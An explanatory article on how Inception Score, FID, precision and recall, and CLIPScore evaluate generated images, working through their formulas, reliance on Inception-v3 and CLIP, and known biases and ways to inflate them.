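# What FID, Inception Score, Precision and Recall, and CLIPScore Measure in Generated Images, and What Each Depends On

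## What each score takes as input: generated images, real images, prompts and a pretrained network

An image generator is a model, nearly always a neural network, that produces new images from random noise, a class label such as "goldfish", or a written prompt. Developers regularly compare a generator with earlier versions, other models, or the same model with one setting changed. It is impractical to look through tens of thousands of samples for every comparison, so researchers use automatic scores. Four kinds are common. The Inception Score (IS), the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), and precision and recall measure how realistic and varied a set of images is. CLIPScore measures how well an image matches its prompt.

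People can judge generated images instead, and Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues (2016) tried this in *Improved Techniques for Training GANs*. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator against a second network that learns to tell real images from generated ones. The researchers paid annotators on Amazon Mechanical Turk to make the same distinction. The results varied with the task setup and the annotators' motivation. They also changed drastically when the researchers told annotators about their mistakes, because people who know what to look for find more flaws. This makes studies from different laboratories hard to compare, so the paper proposed the Inception Score as an alternative.

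Likelihood, another standard statistical measure, is the probability that a model assigns to real data it was not trained on. *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall* (Sajjadi, Bachem and colleagues, 2018) points out that many image generators can produce any number of images but provide no efficient way to compute the probability of a particular one. Even when likelihood can be computed, a model may have high likelihood and poor images, or the reverse. The scores therefore require the generator's images but no information about how it works inside.

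### Fidelity, diversity and prompt alignment

Two of the things a score can measure are fidelity, which is how realistic the individual images are, and diversity, which is how much of the variety of real images the generated set covers. *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues, 2019) treats these as separate goals. A generator that returned the same realistic photograph of a dog 50,000 times would have high fidelity but almost no diversity. Less extreme cases occur in practice. Sajjadi and colleagues show one GAN that generates convincing handwritten digits but only some of the ten, and another that generates poor digits that appear to cover all ten.

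Prompt alignment is how well an image shows what its text prompt asked for, so measuring it requires both the image and the prompt. If the prompt asks for a blue bicycle and the generator returns a perfectly realistic image of a red one, IS and FID can't detect the mismatch because they don't take the prompt as input. *Guidance Matters* (2026) states this limit and names CLIP similarity as the simplest remedy.

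Precision measures fidelity, recall measures diversity, and CLIPScore measures alignment with the prompt. IS and FID each combine fidelity and diversity into one number, so FID can improve because the images became more varied, even if they are no more realistic. *RT-Lynx* (2026) accurately describes FID as reflecting fidelity and diversity jointly, whereas *SODA* (2026) describes a lower FID as a sign of higher fidelity and realism.

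The scores a paper reports depend on the type of generator. *SODA* reports FID, IS, precision and recall for a model that generates from class labels, and FID and CLIPScore for one that generates from prompts. *Information-Theoretic Classifier-Free Guidance with Adaptive Schedule Optimization* (2026) divides its scores in much the same way. Some papers also report scores for human preference, which none of the four families here measures directly. *T-DIG* (2026) groups preference and aesthetics scores separately, and warns that two of them, ImageReward and HPSv3, mix preference with alignment.

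### Why the scores compare feature vectors and not pixels

Subtracting a generated image from a real one pixel by pixel is a poor way to measure how similar they look. If the camera moves an inch to the left between two photographs of the same dog, most people would call the photographs nearly identical, but the pixel values differ at every edge and patch of fur. A slight blur changes most pixels only a little, yet it can make a picture look obviously wrong.

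There are also no natural pairs of real and generated images to subtract, because the generator's images should look as if they came from the same source as the real ones without matching any of them. Sajjadi and colleagues cite strong empirical evidence that comparing samples in pixel space can rank a worse model above a better one.

The common approach is to run every image through a network already trained to classify photographs and record the numbers that one of its layers produces before the final output. These numbers are the image's feature vector. A classifier has to give a dog the same label wherever it appears in the image, in sun or in shade, so its later layers tend to produce similar numbers for images with similar content. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues found that features from a late layer worked considerably better for their purposes than features that keep more of the spatial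 layout. They suggest this may be because a sparse sample of images rarely contains two with nearly the same arrangement.

The drawback is that the score depends on the network. Any detail the network discards when it computes the feature vector cannot affect the score, even if a person would easily see it in the image.

### Inception-v3

IS and FID use Inception-v3, a network for classifying photographs that Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision*. They trained it on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that Barratt and Sharma (2018), in *A Note on the Inception Score*, put at 1.2 million images in 1,000 classes. The classes include container ships, fox squirrels and particular breeds of dog. In 2015 the network set a record on held-out ImageNet photographs, with its top guess wrong 21.2% of the time and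 the right answer missing from its top five guesses 5.6% of the time.

The network takes an image as a grid of 299 by 299 pixels with three colour values each, or 268,203 numbers. Successive layers of filters shrink the grid and lengthen the list of numbers at each position, from 35 by 35 positions with 288 numbers each to 17 by 17 with 768 and then 8 by 8 with 2,048. A pooling layer, often labelled "pool3" in code, combines the 64 positions into a single list of 2,048 numbers, called the Inception features. A final layer turns these features into one raw value per class, and the softmax function converts those values into probabilities that add up to 1.

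IS uses the class probabilities that the Inception network outputs. For FID, *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues, 2017) follows the same computation but uses the last pooling layer, one step before the class probabilities.

Generators rarely produce images of 299 by 299 pixels, so the software resizes them. The package torch-fidelity, widely used for these scores, does this to every image before Inception v3's first layer (*Source code for torch_fidelity.feature_extractor_inceptionv3*). A 1,024 by 1,024 image loses more than nine tenths of its pixels. The same step stretches a 32 by 32 image from CIFAR-10, a small dataset popular in the GAN years, to over nine times its width.

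The name "Inception-v3" also does not identify a single set of weights (the numbers a network learns in training). Salimans and colleagues used a file that Google dated 5 December 2015, and the original FID code uses it too. The release notes for pytorch-fid's *FID Inception weights* warn that it differs from the Inception model that ships with PyTorch, a machine-learning library. The last layer of the 2015 file has 1,008 outputs for 1,000 classes. A comment in a developers' discussion, reproduced on Lightrun as *Why choose num_classes=1008 when creating the model?*, attributes the extra eight to compatibility with an older system inside Google. In the same thread, a pytorch-fid maintainer calls the original Inception Score code's use of all 1,008 outputs a bug, and adds that anyone who wants scores comparable with published ones has to reproduce it.

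That problem doesn't affect FID, which doesn't use the last layer, but other differences do. The notes at the top of *inception model*, a code file on the Hugging Face site, list two more differences from PyTorch's version, both in how layers pool neighbouring values. These layers come before the 2,048 numbers, so the differences change the features, and an FID computed with PyTorch's stock network is not the FID that other people report. A comment in torch-fidelity's code describes one of the two, a maximum where other Inception models take an average, as likely an error in this implementation. The field has kept it so that scores stay comparable. *Information-Theoretic Classifier-Free Guidance with Adaptive Schedule Optimization*, from June 2026, still computes both FID and IS for one of its models with the December 2015 network.

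### Which network each score uses

Inception-v3 is so common in this work that people sometimes assume all four families run on it. They do not.

IS and FID use Inception-v3 by definition. *High-fidelity performance metrics for generative models in PyTorch* lists several other networks that torch-fidelity users can choose, but a score computed with one of them is a different quantity on a different scale.

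Precision and recall can be computed with different pretrained networks. Sajjadi and colleagues used Inception features in 2018. A year later, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues redefined the calculation and switched to VGG-16, another image classifier, using the numbers after its second fully connected layer. MMagic, an image generation toolkit, also uses VGG-16 for precision and recall. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues found that the scores behaved very similarly with Inception-v3, which suggests that trends carry over between the two networks, but the values themselves are not interchangeable. A paper that reports precision and recall should therefore name its network.

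CLIPScore uses CLIP because Inception-v3 cannot take text as input. CLIP has an image network and a text network, which output vectors of the same length. *CLIPScore* (Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues, 2021) describes how CLIP was trained on 400 million image-caption pairs from the web to pull the vectors of true pairs together and push those of mismatched pairs apart. The paper uses the ViT-B/32 version, which takes images of 224 by 224 pixels and outputs 512 numbers for each image or text. Other versions are in use, and scores from different versions should not be compared.

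| Score | What it takes in | Reference images? | Prompts? | Network | Better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception Score | Generated images | No | No | Inception-v3, class probabilities | Higher |
| FID | Generated and real images | Yes | No | Inception-v3, 2,048-number pooling layer | Lower |
| Precision | Generated and real images | Yes | No | Inception-v3 or VGG-16 | Higher |
| Recall | Generated and real images | Yes | No | Inception-v3 or VGG-16 | Higher |
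| CLIPScore | Generated images, each with its prompt | No | Yes | CLIP | Higher |

FID has a "No" under prompts because its calculation receives two sets of images and no text. A text-to-image model still needs prompts to generate its images, and the choice of prompts affects which images it produces.

### Two meanings of "reference"

FID, precision and recall compare generated images with a set of real images, called the reference dataset. Heusel and colleagues used every image in the training set as the reference and compared them with 50,000 generated images. pytorch-fid, a PyTorch package for calculating FID, lets a user save the reference dataset's statistics to a file and use that file instead of the images in later runs, though someone still has to choose the images used to compute those statistics.

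The full title of the CLIPScore paper calls the score "reference-free", and there the word means something else. Hessel and colleagues were working on image captioning, where a program writes a caption for a given photograph and the question is whether the caption is any good. Older scores compared the program's caption with captions that people had written for the same photograph, typically four or five of them. Those human captions are the references. CLIPScore does without them, by comparing the caption with the photograph directly. (The same paper offers a variant, RefCLIPScore, that brings the human captions back in.)

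When CLIPScore evaluates a generator, the text is given and the image is judged, but the calculation is the same as for captions. In the CLIPScore paper, "reference-free" means only that no reference captions are needed, though the score needs no reference images either. Work on image quality uses a related label, "no-reference". *RT-Lynx* applies it to a CLIP-based score that compares a single image with phrases such as "high quality" and "low quality" and needs no other image.

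The only images the Inception Score takes as input are generated ones, which Heusel and colleagues counted as its drawback. It evaluates them using ImageNet's classes. A generator scores well if Inception-v3 confidently assigns each image to one class and the images are spread over many classes. Barratt and Sharma argue that this makes the score misleading for generators trained on anything other than ImageNet, and they had seen people use it on bedrooms, flowers and celebrity faces. Even for real photographs from CIFAR-10, whose ten classes include cats and trucks, the classes that Inception-v3 predicted most often included "milk can", "threshing machine" and "hartebeest". Someone evaluating a bedroom generator with FID can use real bedroom images as the reference dataset, but the Inception Score has no reference dataset to change, so adapting it would require training a different classifier.

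## Computing the Inception Score from generated images alone

To compute the Inception Score you need a set of generated images and a copy of Inception-v3. The calculation has four steps:

1. Generate about 50,000 images and run each one through Inception-v3. Keep the 1,000 class probabilities for each image, written p(y|x), the probability of class y given image x.
2. Average the 50,000 lists of probabilities into a single list, p(y), which describes how the whole set spreads over the classes.
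3. For each image, compute the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of p(y|x) from p(y). For every class, multiply the image's probability by the natural logarithm of that probability divided by the average one, then add up the 1,000 results. The divergence is 0 when the two lists are identical and grows as they move apart.
4. Average the 50,000 divergences and raise *e* to that power.

$$\mathrm{IS} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{y} p(y|x_i)\,\ln\frac{p(y|x_i)}{p(y)}\right)$$

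Salimans and colleagues recommend a sample this large because the score partly measures diversity. They added the exponential only to make the values easier to compare.

The formula uses neither real photographs nor the class labels given to the generator. Papers still get this wrong. *BLM-SGAN* (2026), on generating bird pictures from descriptions, describes the KL divergence as comparing generated images with real ones, and treats a high score as a sign that images match their class labels. But a generator that returned perfect toasters for "goldfish" and perfect goldfish for "toaster" would score the same as one that got both right.

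### A two-class example

Suppose the classifier has only two classes, cat and dog. For half of the images it predicts (0.9, 0.1), and for the other half (0.1, 0.9). The average prediction is (0.5, 0.5). Each prediction has the same divergence from the average, 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.368, so the score is exp(0.368), or about 1.44.

If the classifier predicts (0.9, 0.1) for every image, the average is also (0.9, 0.1), each image's divergence from the average is 0, and the score is 1, the lowest possible. A set of grey smudges also scores 1 if the classifier predicts (0.5, 0.5) for all of them.

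With two classes, the maximum score is 2, which requires the classifier to be certain about each image and the images to be split evenly between cats and dogs. One perfect cat picture and one perfect dog picture, each repeated 25,000 times, would meet both conditions. With ImageNet's classes, a generator that produced only one such picture per class could reach the maximum of 1,000. *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them* (Chong and Forsyth, 2019) lists the score's inability to detect this collapse within a class among its known faults. The pictures could even be copies of training photographs, so Barratt and Sharma want anyone who reports the score to add evidence that the model has not memorised its training data.

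### The score as a difference of two entropies

Entropy measures how spread out a list of probabilities is. It is 0 when one class has all the probability, and highest when every class has the same share. The logarithm of the Inception Score is the difference between two entropies:

$$\ln \mathrm{IS} = H(y) - H(y|x)$$

H(y) is the entropy of the average prediction, and H(y|x) is the average entropy of the predictions for single images. The logarithm of the ratio in step 3 equals ln p(y|x) − ln p(y). The first term gives −H(y|x) when averaged over images. In the second term, ln p(y) is the same for every image, so averaging turns its weight p(y|x) into p(y) and gives H(y).

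H(y) is meant to measure diversity, because it is high when the set covers many classes evenly. H(y|x) is meant to measure fidelity, on the assumption that a clear picture of one object produces a confident prediction.

| Predictions | H(y) | H(y\|x) | IS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half (0.9, 0.1), half (0.1, 0.9) | 0.693 | 0.325 | 1.45 |
| All (0.9, 0.1) | 0.325 | 0.325 | 1 |
| All (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 1 |
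| Half (1, 0), half (0, 1) | 0.693 | 0 | 2 |

Raising *e* to an entropy gives an effective number of classes, which is exactly k when the probability is spread evenly over k classes. The Inception Score is therefore the effective number of classes in the whole set divided by the effective number in a typical single prediction. In the table's top row, that is 2 divided by 1.38.

### Splits and sample size

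Most researchers compute the Inception Score on splits of the 50,000 images rather than on the whole set at once. The original recommendation was to use ten splits of 5,000 and report the mean and standard deviation of their scores. *Deterministic Decomposition of Stochastic Generative Dynamics* (2026) still reports a mean and standard deviation over splits.

Smaller splits lower the score. Each split's average prediction comes only from its own images, and a small sample misses some classes and over-represents others by chance, so H(y) comes out too low. Barratt and Sharma got 9.91 from 50,000 images scored together and 9.81 from the same number in 20 splits. The effect is larger with more classes. If a generator's predictions were fully confident and fell at random over 1,000 equally likely classes, the score would be about 10% too low for splits of 5,000 images and 1% too low for 50,000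 images scored together, according to a standard approximation.

Chong and Forsyth showed that the size of this bias also depends on the generator, so using the same number of images for two models does not remove it. To remove it, they compute the score at several sample sizes, plot it against 1/N, and extend the straight line to an infinite sample. They conclude that nobody should compare generators on scores from a finite sample, which is too strict for models whose scores differ by a factor of two but fair for close ones. In 50 runs with 5,000 images each, one ImageNet model averaged 92.96 with a standard deviation of 2.1, so a gap of two or three points at that sample size may be chance.

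The score also depends on the order of the images when they are scored in splits. Barratt and Sharma report a score of about 64 for ImageNet's validation images (real photographs held out of training), while other papers report more than 160. The lower score may be due to the images being sorted by class. Each split of 5,000 would then hold only 100 classes and could score about 100 at most. Shuffling the images before splitting them avoids this problem.

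### Agreement with human judgement

Salimans and colleagues checked the score against the judgments of their Mechanical Turk annotators. Given an even mix of real CIFAR-10 images and images from the team's best model, annotators labelled 78.7% correctly. When the researchers kept only the top 1% of samples by Inception Score, accuracy fell to 71.4%, so the high-scoring images were harder to tell from real ones. Real images also had the highest score of any set, and models that had even partly collapsed scored low.

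This is modest support. Guessing would give 50%, so people still spotted many of the best-scoring fakes, and the researchers could sort the unfiltered mix with over 95% accuracy. The filtering test used single images, so it gives little evidence about whether the score tracks diversity. The wider claim of agreement rests partly on the researchers' own impression of the samples.

### Barratt and Sharma's objections

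Barratt and Sharma argue that the Inception Score is a poor guide for comparing models, though they do not dispute that it often agrees with human judgment. In their first example, a perfect generator scores lower than unrealistic ones. The real data are single numbers, half drawn from a bell curve centred on −1 and half from an overlapping curve centred on 1. The best possible classifier is unsure which curve produced a number near zero, but almost certain for numbers far from it. A perfect generator produces many numbers near zero, which lowers its score. A generator that produces only enormous numbers, half negative and half positive, reaches the maximum score of 2, although such numbers almost never occur in the data. Even a uniform spread from −100 to 100 scores higher than the true distribution. This can happen because a classifier learns where the border between classes lies, so it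 can be very confident about inputs unlike anything real.

They also found that the score depends on details of the network that have nothing to do with image quality. They scored the same 50,000 real CIFAR-10 images with two copies of Inception-v3, one from the PyTorch library and one from Keras. The copies were almost equally accurate on ImageNet (77.2% and 77.7%), but they gave scores of 9.74 and 10.85. Zhou, Cai and colleagues (2017), in *Activation Maximization Generative Adversarial Nets*, list a CIFAR-10 score of 8.09 for Salimans and colleagues' model and 8.91 for their own, an improvement smaller than the gap between the two copies. Two scores are comparable only if they come from the same weights. *iADD* (2026) replaces Inception-v3 with CLIP and treats the numbers in CLIP's image vector as if they were class scores, with 1,080 samples per case. The paper calls the result an Inception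 Score, but its values are not comparable to the usual ones.

They object to using the score on other datasets partly because Inception-v3 gives CIFAR-10 images odd class names, and partly because its predictions for them are uncertain. They measured this uncertainty in bits, where an even spread over 1,000 classes is about 10. The average was 1.97 bits for ImageNet validation images, 4.66 for CIFAR-10 photographs and 6.51 for random coloured noise, so by this measure real CIFAR-10 photographs are closer to noise than to ImageNet photographs. One reason is that ImageNet has many breeds of cat, which split the probability for "cat" between them. They recommend a classifier trained on the same data as the generator, but many researchers still use the original score. *Benchmarking Vanilla GAN, DCGAN, and WGAN Architectures for MRI Reconstruction* (2026) compares three models by Inception Score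 on greyscale images in the style of brain scans, though it concedes that the score was not designed for such images.

Finally, the score is easy to cheat. Salimans and colleagues had warned that optimising it directly would produce adversarial examples, images altered so that a classifier confidently gives an answer no person would. Barratt and Sharma did this by starting from random pixels, picking a class, and adjusting the pixels 100 times in whatever direction raised the probability of that class, then moving on to the next class. The resulting noise scored 986 out of 1,000. Starting from the output of a GAN trained on CIFAR-10, they reached 900 with images that looked no more natural than before. At the time, the best published scores on CIFAR-10 were below 10.

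They also worry about indirect optimisation, since researchers who use the score to decide when to stop training or which settings to keep are selecting for it. Recent work makes that worry more concrete. In *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026) trained an ImageNet generator directly on Inception-based scores, with a learning rate 100 times their usual one. The generator reached an Inception Score of 660 and an excellent FID of 2.09, but its images had visible artefacts and unnatural colours.

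### Whether the two entropies measure diversity and fidelity

Zhou and colleagues disputed the standard interpretation of the formula. When they trained GANs on CIFAR-10, H(y) usually fell, although it should rise as a model learns to produce more varied images. H(y|x) was also an unreliable sign of fidelity, because it varied widely among real photographs. It averaged 2.14 for real trucks and 3.80 for real birds, so a model could improve its score by generating more trucks.

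They argue that the score as a whole mainly tracks diversity. In a simulation, they gave each point its own class, deleted points at random, and found that the score generally rose with the number of classes left. They found no reliable evidence that it measures the quality of single images, and suggest that it seems to do so because models that produce varied images also tend to produce good ones. Their alternative, the AM Score, uses a classifier trained on the same dataset as the generator and compares the class mix of the generated images with that of the training set. Under a CIFAR-10 classifier, 99.6% of the real images had an entropy below 0.05, so an uncertain prediction from that classifier does suggest a bad image. An earlier fix, the Mode Score, was also meant to account for the training set's class mix, but *Inception Score, Label Smoothing, Gradient Vanishing and -log(D_r(x))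 Alternative* (Zhou, Zhang and Wang, 2017) proved that the added term cancels out, making the Mode Score equal to the Inception Score.

A year later, Brock, Donahue and Simonyan (2018) described the score in nearly opposite terms in *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis*. Their model, BigGAN, turns random numbers and a class label into an image. When they restricted the random numbers to a narrow range, individual images improved, images of the same class became more alike, and the Inception Score rose. They compared the score to precision, a measure of fidelity.

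Both descriptions can be right because the generators differ. BigGAN receives a class label for each image, and the usual ImageNet test uses 50 generated images for each of the 1,000 classes. If the model follows its labels reasonably well, H(y) is close to its maximum, and the score can improve only if Inception-v3 classifies the images more confidently. A generator without labels can drop whole classes, which lowers H(y). For the labelled models that dominate ImageNet tables, the Inception Score therefore mostly measures how easily Inception-v3 can classify each image.

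### How a model can score above real images

Real photographs are often hard to classify because, for example, a dog is half hidden behind a sofa or shares the picture with a bicycle. Barratt and Sharma measured an average prediction entropy of 1.97 bits on ImageNet validation images, which means a typical prediction spreads over about four classes. Even a set of such photographs spread evenly across all 1,000 classes could therefore score only about 255. A generator that avoids hard-to-classify images can score higher than real photographs do.

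The guidance scale has this effect in diffusion models, which turn noise into an image step by step. In classifier guidance, which *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (2021) introduced, a separate classifier steers each step towards images that it would label correctly. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, point out that the Inception Score rewards such images by design, and that raising the score this way reduces diversity. They wondered whether guidance raised the score only by exploiting weaknesses in the classifier used to compute it, so they built a version of guidance that uses no classifier. It produced much the same trade-off, which suggests that guided images really are easier to recognise.

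A higher Inception Score can come with a much worse FID. For one small model in *Setting-Matched and Semantics-Scaled Benchmarking of One-Step Generative Models* (2026), raising the guidance scale from 1 to 7 increased the Inception Score from 205 to 346 but worsened FID from 7.7 to 25.1.

Even for real images, the score depends on which ones are used. At 128 by 128 pixels, Brock and colleagues report 233 for ImageNet's training images and 166 for its validation images. Inception-v3 learned from the training images, so it is more confident about them. If a generator scores higher than the validation images, as every model in Yang and colleagues' main comparison does, its images are easy to classify but not necessarily more realistic than photographs.

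### Why ImageNet papers still report it

Researchers kept using the score on ImageNet partly because Inception-v3's classes match that dataset's, so the objection to using it on other datasets doesn't apply. The score also takes almost no extra computation. The evaluation code from *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* calculates it from the same Inception-v3 pass that gives FID, and *From Pixels, Without Pre-training* (2026) was still using that code in October 2026. Yang and colleagues had shown how much the score can be raised without improving the images, but they still report it so that readers can compare their models with earlier ones.

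A very low Inception Score is still informative. When Yang and colleagues made a generator designed for 50 steps produce each image in one step, its score fell from 288.5 to 2.0, and the images were unrecognisable.

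## Computing FID against a reference dataset

Heusel and colleagues computed FID in four steps:

1. Run every reference image through Inception-v3 and keep its 2,048 Inception features.
2. Generate 50,000 images and extract their features in the same way.
3. Compute the mean and the covariance of each set of features.
4. Put the two means and the two covariances into this formula:

$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert m_g - m_r \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(C_g + C_r - 2\,(C_g C_r)^{1/2}\right)$$

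Here *g* is the generated set and *r* is the reference set. FID is 0 if the two sets have the same mean and covariance, and it has no upper limit.

The mean *m* is the average feature vector of a set of images, so it has 2,048 numbers. The covariance *C* is a 2,048 × 2,048 table. Its diagonal holds the variance of each feature, which measures how widely that feature varies from image to image. Every other entry measures how strongly two features vary together. Each pair of features appears twice, so the table has 2,098,176 distinct entries. The formula uses nothing else about the images, but these numbers depend on which reference images the researchers choose, how many images they generate and how their software resizes the images.

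### The mean term and the covariance term

The mean term, ‖m_g − m_r‖², is the sum of the squared differences between the two average feature vectors across their 2,048 dimensions. *Evaluation Metrics for Conditional Image Generation* (2020) describes it as measuring the distance between the centres of the two distributions. It is large when the generated images, on average, have far more or far less of some features than the reference images.

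The rest of the formula compares the covariances. Tr is the trace, the sum of a table's diagonal entries, so Tr(C_g) adds up the variances of all the features in the generated set. The power ½ means the matrix square root, which is the table that gives C_gC_r when multiplied by itself. Taking the square root of each entry separately would generally give a different answer.

The matrix root plays the part that 2ab plays in a² + b² − 2ab. Suppose no two features were correlated. Both tables would then have zeros everywhere off the diagonal, and the root would hold, for each feature, the product of its two standard deviations (a standard deviation, σ, is the square root of a variance). The covariance term would shrink to a sum of squared differences:

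$$\sum_{j}\left(\sigma_{g,j}^2 + \sigma_{r,j}^2 - 2\,\sigma_{g,j}\,\sigma_{r,j}\right) = \sum_{j}\left(\sigma_{g,j} - \sigma_{r,j}\right)^2$$

Real features do correlate, and the covariance term depends on those correlations too. For example, a network might have only two features, one for wheels and one for roads, each with mean 0 and variance 1 in both the real and the generated images. In the real images, wheels and roads tend to appear together, with a correlation of 0.8. In the generated images, wheels tend to appear where there is no road, with a correlation of −0.8. The four variances add up to 4. The product of the two covariance matrices has 0.36 in both diagonal entries and zeros elsewhere, so its square root has 0.6 in both diagonal entries and a trace of 1.2. The covariance term is therefore 4 − 2 × 1.2 = 1.6.

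Many papers, including Lee and Kim's *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (2026), instead write the root as (C_r^{1/2} C_g C_r^{1/2})^{1/2}. The two roots are different matrices with the same trace, so FID is the same either way. Jia, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions*, call the root numerically unstable and count it among the reasons FID is sensitive to implementation details. Gallegati, Bianchini and colleagues (2026), in *APEX*, measured 11 to 19 seconds for FID once the features were ready, most of it spent on matrix square roots. The time for the roots doesn't depend on the number of images, because the matrices are always 2,048 by 2,048.

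### The link to the 2-Wasserstein distance

The formula gives the squared 2-Wasserstein distance between two Gaussian distributions (bell curves, extended here to 2,048 dimensions). To find the 2-Wasserstein distance between any two distributions, pair up their points so that the average squared distance within pairs is as small as possible, then take the square root of that average. For most distributions, finding the best pairing is a hard search. For two Gaussians it is a shift followed by a stretch, which Lee and Kim write as

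$$T(x) = m_g + A\,(x - m_r)$$

The matrix A stretches or squeezes the reference Gaussian to match the generated set's covariance. FID is the average squared distance between x and T(x).

Papers report FID as a squared distance, so its scale can mislead. A model whose FID improves from 16 to 4 has halved the distance between the two Gaussians, from 4 to 2.

Wu (2026), in *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances*, traces the "Fréchet" in FID to a 1957 paper by Maurice Fréchet on measuring the distance between two probability distributions. Fréchet worked in one dimension and built on a definition by Paul Lévy. In 1982 Dowson and Landau extended the result to Gaussians in any number of dimensions, giving the formula that Heusel and colleagues applied to Inception features. FID does not use the other "Fréchet distance", which is between curves and goes back to Fréchet's 1906 thesis. Wu thinks "Wasserstein"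 would have been just as natural a name for the score.

### Why two moments, and why a Gaussian

Heusel and colleagues started from the fact that two distributions are the same exactly when every function in a rich enough family has the same average under both. This family is usually the polynomials, and the averages of x, x², x³ and so on are a distribution's moments. The researchers computed the polynomials on Inception features instead of pixels, so that the averages would concern visual content, and used only the first two moments, the mean and the covariance, "for practical reasons".

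Many distributions can have the same mean and covariance, so computing FID requires choosing one. FID uses a Gaussian for the features because, of all distributions with a given mean and covariance, the Gaussian has the highest entropy and so adds the least information beyond them.

A Gaussian is a reasonable default when only the mean and covariance are known, but that gives no reason to expect Inception features to be Gaussian, and anyone who has the features can check. *A Stochastic Analysis Perspective on Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that FID compares Gaussian approximations of the two sets' Inception features, not the data and generated distributions directly.

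### One-dimensional examples

With a single feature, the formula becomes

$$d^2 = (m_g - m_r)^2 + (\sigma_g - \sigma_r)^2$$

The table applies it to several generated sets, all compared with a reference that has mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

| Generated set | Mean | Standard deviation | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted | 0.3 | 1 | 0.09 |
| Too narrow | 0 | 0.7 | 0.09 |
| Too wide | 0 | 1.3 | 0.09 |
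| Shifted and too narrow | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.18 |
| One value, 0, repeated | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Half at −1, half at +1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A generator whose images are all slightly off, one that has lost 30% of its spread, and one with 30% too much spread all score 0.09. The total alone doesn't show which fault a model has, although the faults need different repairs. Anyone with the means and covariances can at least report the mean term and the covariance term separately, but few papers do.

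The same mixture of faults appears in real features. Lee and Kim compared the output of Stable Diffusion 1.5, a text-to-image model, with COCO, a collection of captioned photographs of everyday scenes, and got an FID of 14.6. They then split the FID into a sum of contributions from separate directions in the 2,048-dimensional feature space. One direction accounted for 24% of the total. By matching directions with written descriptions, they found that this one ran mostly from cluttered scenes to pictures of a single subject. The generated images sat 0.69 standard deviations towards the single-subject end, a shift like the one in the first row of the table.

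Another direction accounted for 3.8% and was more loosely related to brightness, weather and whether the scene was indoors. It showed no shift, but the generated images had 0.56 times the variance of the real ones along it, or about three quarters of the standard deviation, which is close to the second row. Along a third direction, associated with food, the generated images varied slightly too much. The single figure of 14.6 combines all of these differences.

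### What two moments leave out

In the last row of the table, half the values are −1 and half are +1. The mean is 0 and every value lies exactly 1 from it, so the standard deviation is 1. The formula therefore gives a distance of 0 from the standard bell curve, even though values drawn from that curve can fall anywhere and are most often near 0.

The true squared 2-Wasserstein distance between the two is about 0.40. The best pairing sends every positive value of the bell curve to +1 and every negative one to −1, and 0.40 is the average squared move. The formula misses this distance because it replaces the two-valued set with a bell curve before comparing. Wu cites Gelbrich's 1990 theorem that, for given means and covariances, the Gaussian formula gives the smallest squared distance any two distributions could have. Sampling error aside, FID therefore never overstates the squared distance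 between two sets of features, though it can understate it.

FID is also unchanged if the generated and reference sets swap places. Suppose the real images are cats at −1 and dogs at +1, and the generator produces the bell curve. FID would still be 0, the best possible score, even though about 68% of the generated images would lie between −1 and +1, where there are no real images.

An FID of exactly 0 wouldn't establish that two sets match, because FID compares only the mean and covariance of their features, and many different distributions can share both. Luzi, Ortiz Marrero and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating generative networks using Gaussian mixtures of image features*, show five such distributions: a Gaussian, a uniform distribution, a sharply peaked Laplace distribution and two different mixtures of two Gaussians. The FID between any two of them is 0. Chen (2026), in *What FID Hides*,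 proves that for any distribution of features that varies at all and has a finite covariance, a different distribution exists with the same mean and covariance.

The Kernel Inception Distance (KID), an alternative score that compares Inception features through polynomials up to the third degree, cannot distinguish the two-valued set from the bell curve either. Chen points out that KID is 0 whenever the moments agree up to the third, and their third moments also match because both are symmetric. They first differ in the fourth moment, which is 1 for the two values and 3 for the bell curve.

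### Inception features are not Gaussian

Inception features aren't Gaussian, so a mean and a covariance don't describe them completely. A Gaussian has a tail on both sides, but Inception-v3 sets negative values to 0 before the pooling layer averages them. As a result, a feature can never be negative, and the values of many features cluster near 0.

The remaining tail is very long, so a feature typically has a small value for most images and a very large one for a few. *TREND* (2021) used ImageNet's validation images to measure the features' kurtosis, which is how heavy a distribution's tails are. Inception features averaged 28.6, even with the cut-off at zero excluded, compared with 3 for a Gaussian.

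Luzi and colleagues formally tested each of the 2,048 features for normality, using all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, and every feature failed. This alone doesn't show that the departure from a bell curve is large, because with 50,000 images such a test rejects even small departures. The kurtosis is better evidence of that. *A Study on the Evaluation of Generative Models* (2022) instead projected the features onto random directions before testing them. Any such projection of a Gaussian is also Gaussian, so if a projection fails the test, the features are not Gaussian. This test is more forgiving, since a weighted sum of many loosely related numbers tends towards a bell curve, but the Inception features still failed it.

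FID's main assumption is that image features are Gaussian. Luzi and colleagues correctly conclude that this assumption is invalid, but FID still accurately compares the means and covariances of two sets of features, whatever shape their distributions have. Wu explains that the formula also gives the true 2-Wasserstein distance for some non-Gaussian distributions, such as uniform distributions over ellipsoids, as long as the two distributions have the same basic shape and differ only by a shift and a stretch. If the generated features have a different basic shape from the real ones, FID does not measure that difference.

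Chen started with 512 small images of random noise and adjusted their pixels to make the mean and covariance of their Inception features match those of an ImageNet reference. The images still looked like noise to a person, but they scored an FID of 24.7, while 512 real ImageNet photographs held out from the reference scored 58.6. Both scores are high because FID comes out too high with so few images, but the photographs should have scored lower than the noise.

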